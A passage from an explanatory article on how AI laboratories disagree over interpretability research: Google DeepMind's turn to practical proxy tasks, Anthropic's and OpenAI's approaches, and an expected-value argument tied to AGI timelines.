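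Google DeepMind's proxy tasks could easily fail to measure gains in human understanding. If a machine-written summary helps a doctor make the right decision, the task counts as a success whether or not the doctor has learned anything. To find out whether the doctor depends on the summary, researchers would have to test the doctor again without it.

### What the laboratories did next

Google DeepMind's pivot is the clearest change of position among the large laboratories, but the company doesn't have a single view. Kim works there, and the company thanks her in its post as one of the people who influenced its thinking. Ian Tenney, who also works there, is one of Orgad's co-authors.

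Anthropic has continued both kinds of work in 2026. Its natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the half-translated training data behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies. This is close to the example Potts was missing, because the fault was accidental and the model's internals helped researchers find its cause. Anthropic's July paper on the thoughts a model can put into words is closer to basic science, though it also produced a tool auditors could use. In August, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced ten known faults without searching through the models' internals, which supports Google DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first.

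OpenAI's work on sparse models is closer to the original ambition, because its researchers want to make an entire model easier to read. But OpenAI also relies on reading its models' chains of thought, a simple method in Google DeepMind's sense that requires no theory of what happens inside the network.

So researchers haven't divided neatly into scientists and engineers. They still disagree, mostly about how long researchers should pursue a question before they have to show a result, and how many should work this way.

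### Which disagreements are about facts?

Some of this dispute depends on how much time remains before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose a ten-year attempt to reverse-engineer models has a 20% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, while practical work would produce 10 units within two years. With no deadline, the long attempt has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20, twice that of the practical work. If there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives before the ten years are over, making the results too late to help, the long attempt's expected value falls to 10, the same as the practical work's. If the chance is 70%, it falls to 6.

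In December 2025, Google DeepMind took seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive in two to five years, and it particularly valued work that would be useful by then. It said it would prefer research with frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thought such research progressed faster. That is also a factual claim, and the history of sparse autoencoders is some evidence for it, but this is only one line of research.

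The calculation also depends on how likely complete reverse-engineering is to succeed. If the chance is 5% instead of 20%, the long attempt is worth 5 even without a deadline. Researchers can get evidence by checking whether explanations of small models stay accurate as the models grow, and whether the unexplained part shrinks.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake might give the long attempt its full value of 20 whether or not it helps to prevent a disaster. Google DeepMind admits that its North Stars matter less to people who aim to understand networks, although it still wants them to test their ideas. Kim and colleagues' position involves both a factual question, whether people who understand a system keep more influence over it, and a question of values, how much accuracy or speed to give up for that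 influence.

People also disagree about which practical results are good. Some researchers think that interpretability should serve only safety, and that using it to make models more capable is harmful because dangerous systems may arrive sooner. Orgad and colleagues want it to improve both safety and performance, and they present its influence on Mamba as a success. Potts goes further and advises the field to diversify away from AI safety. Both sides could agree on what Mamba can do and still disagree about whether anyone should have helped to build it.

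Google DeepMind's advice to individual researchers also depends on what other researchers are doing. One more practical project may add more than one more open-ended project if most researchers follow their curiosity, but less if most have moved to practical work. The team has the impression that curiosity-driven work still dominates but finds it hard to say how many people are attempting complete reverse-engineering. Someone could find out fairly easily by recording the goal and measure of success in each of a few hundred recent papers.
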